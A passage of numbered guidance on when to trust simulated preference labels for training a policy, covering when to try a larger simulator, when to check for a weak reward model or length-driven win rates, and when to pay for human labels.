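3. **If constructed pairs also fail, or the errors involve facts or reasoning, try a larger simulator.** Label a sample with it first, and switch only if agreement rises by more than the margin of error.
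4. **If the labels pass but people don't prefer the policy, keep the simulator.** Look for a weak reward model, excessive training, or a win rate that comes from length.
5. **If a larger simulator makes the same errors, or mistakes could do serious harm, pay for human labels in the affected subjects.** Train one policy on those labels alone and another with the corrected simulated labels, and keep the simulated ones only if people prefer the second policy.
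6. **If the labels pass and people prefer the policy for both helpfulness and harmlessness, it is fit to use on the kinds of prompt tested.** A new subject needs its own sample.
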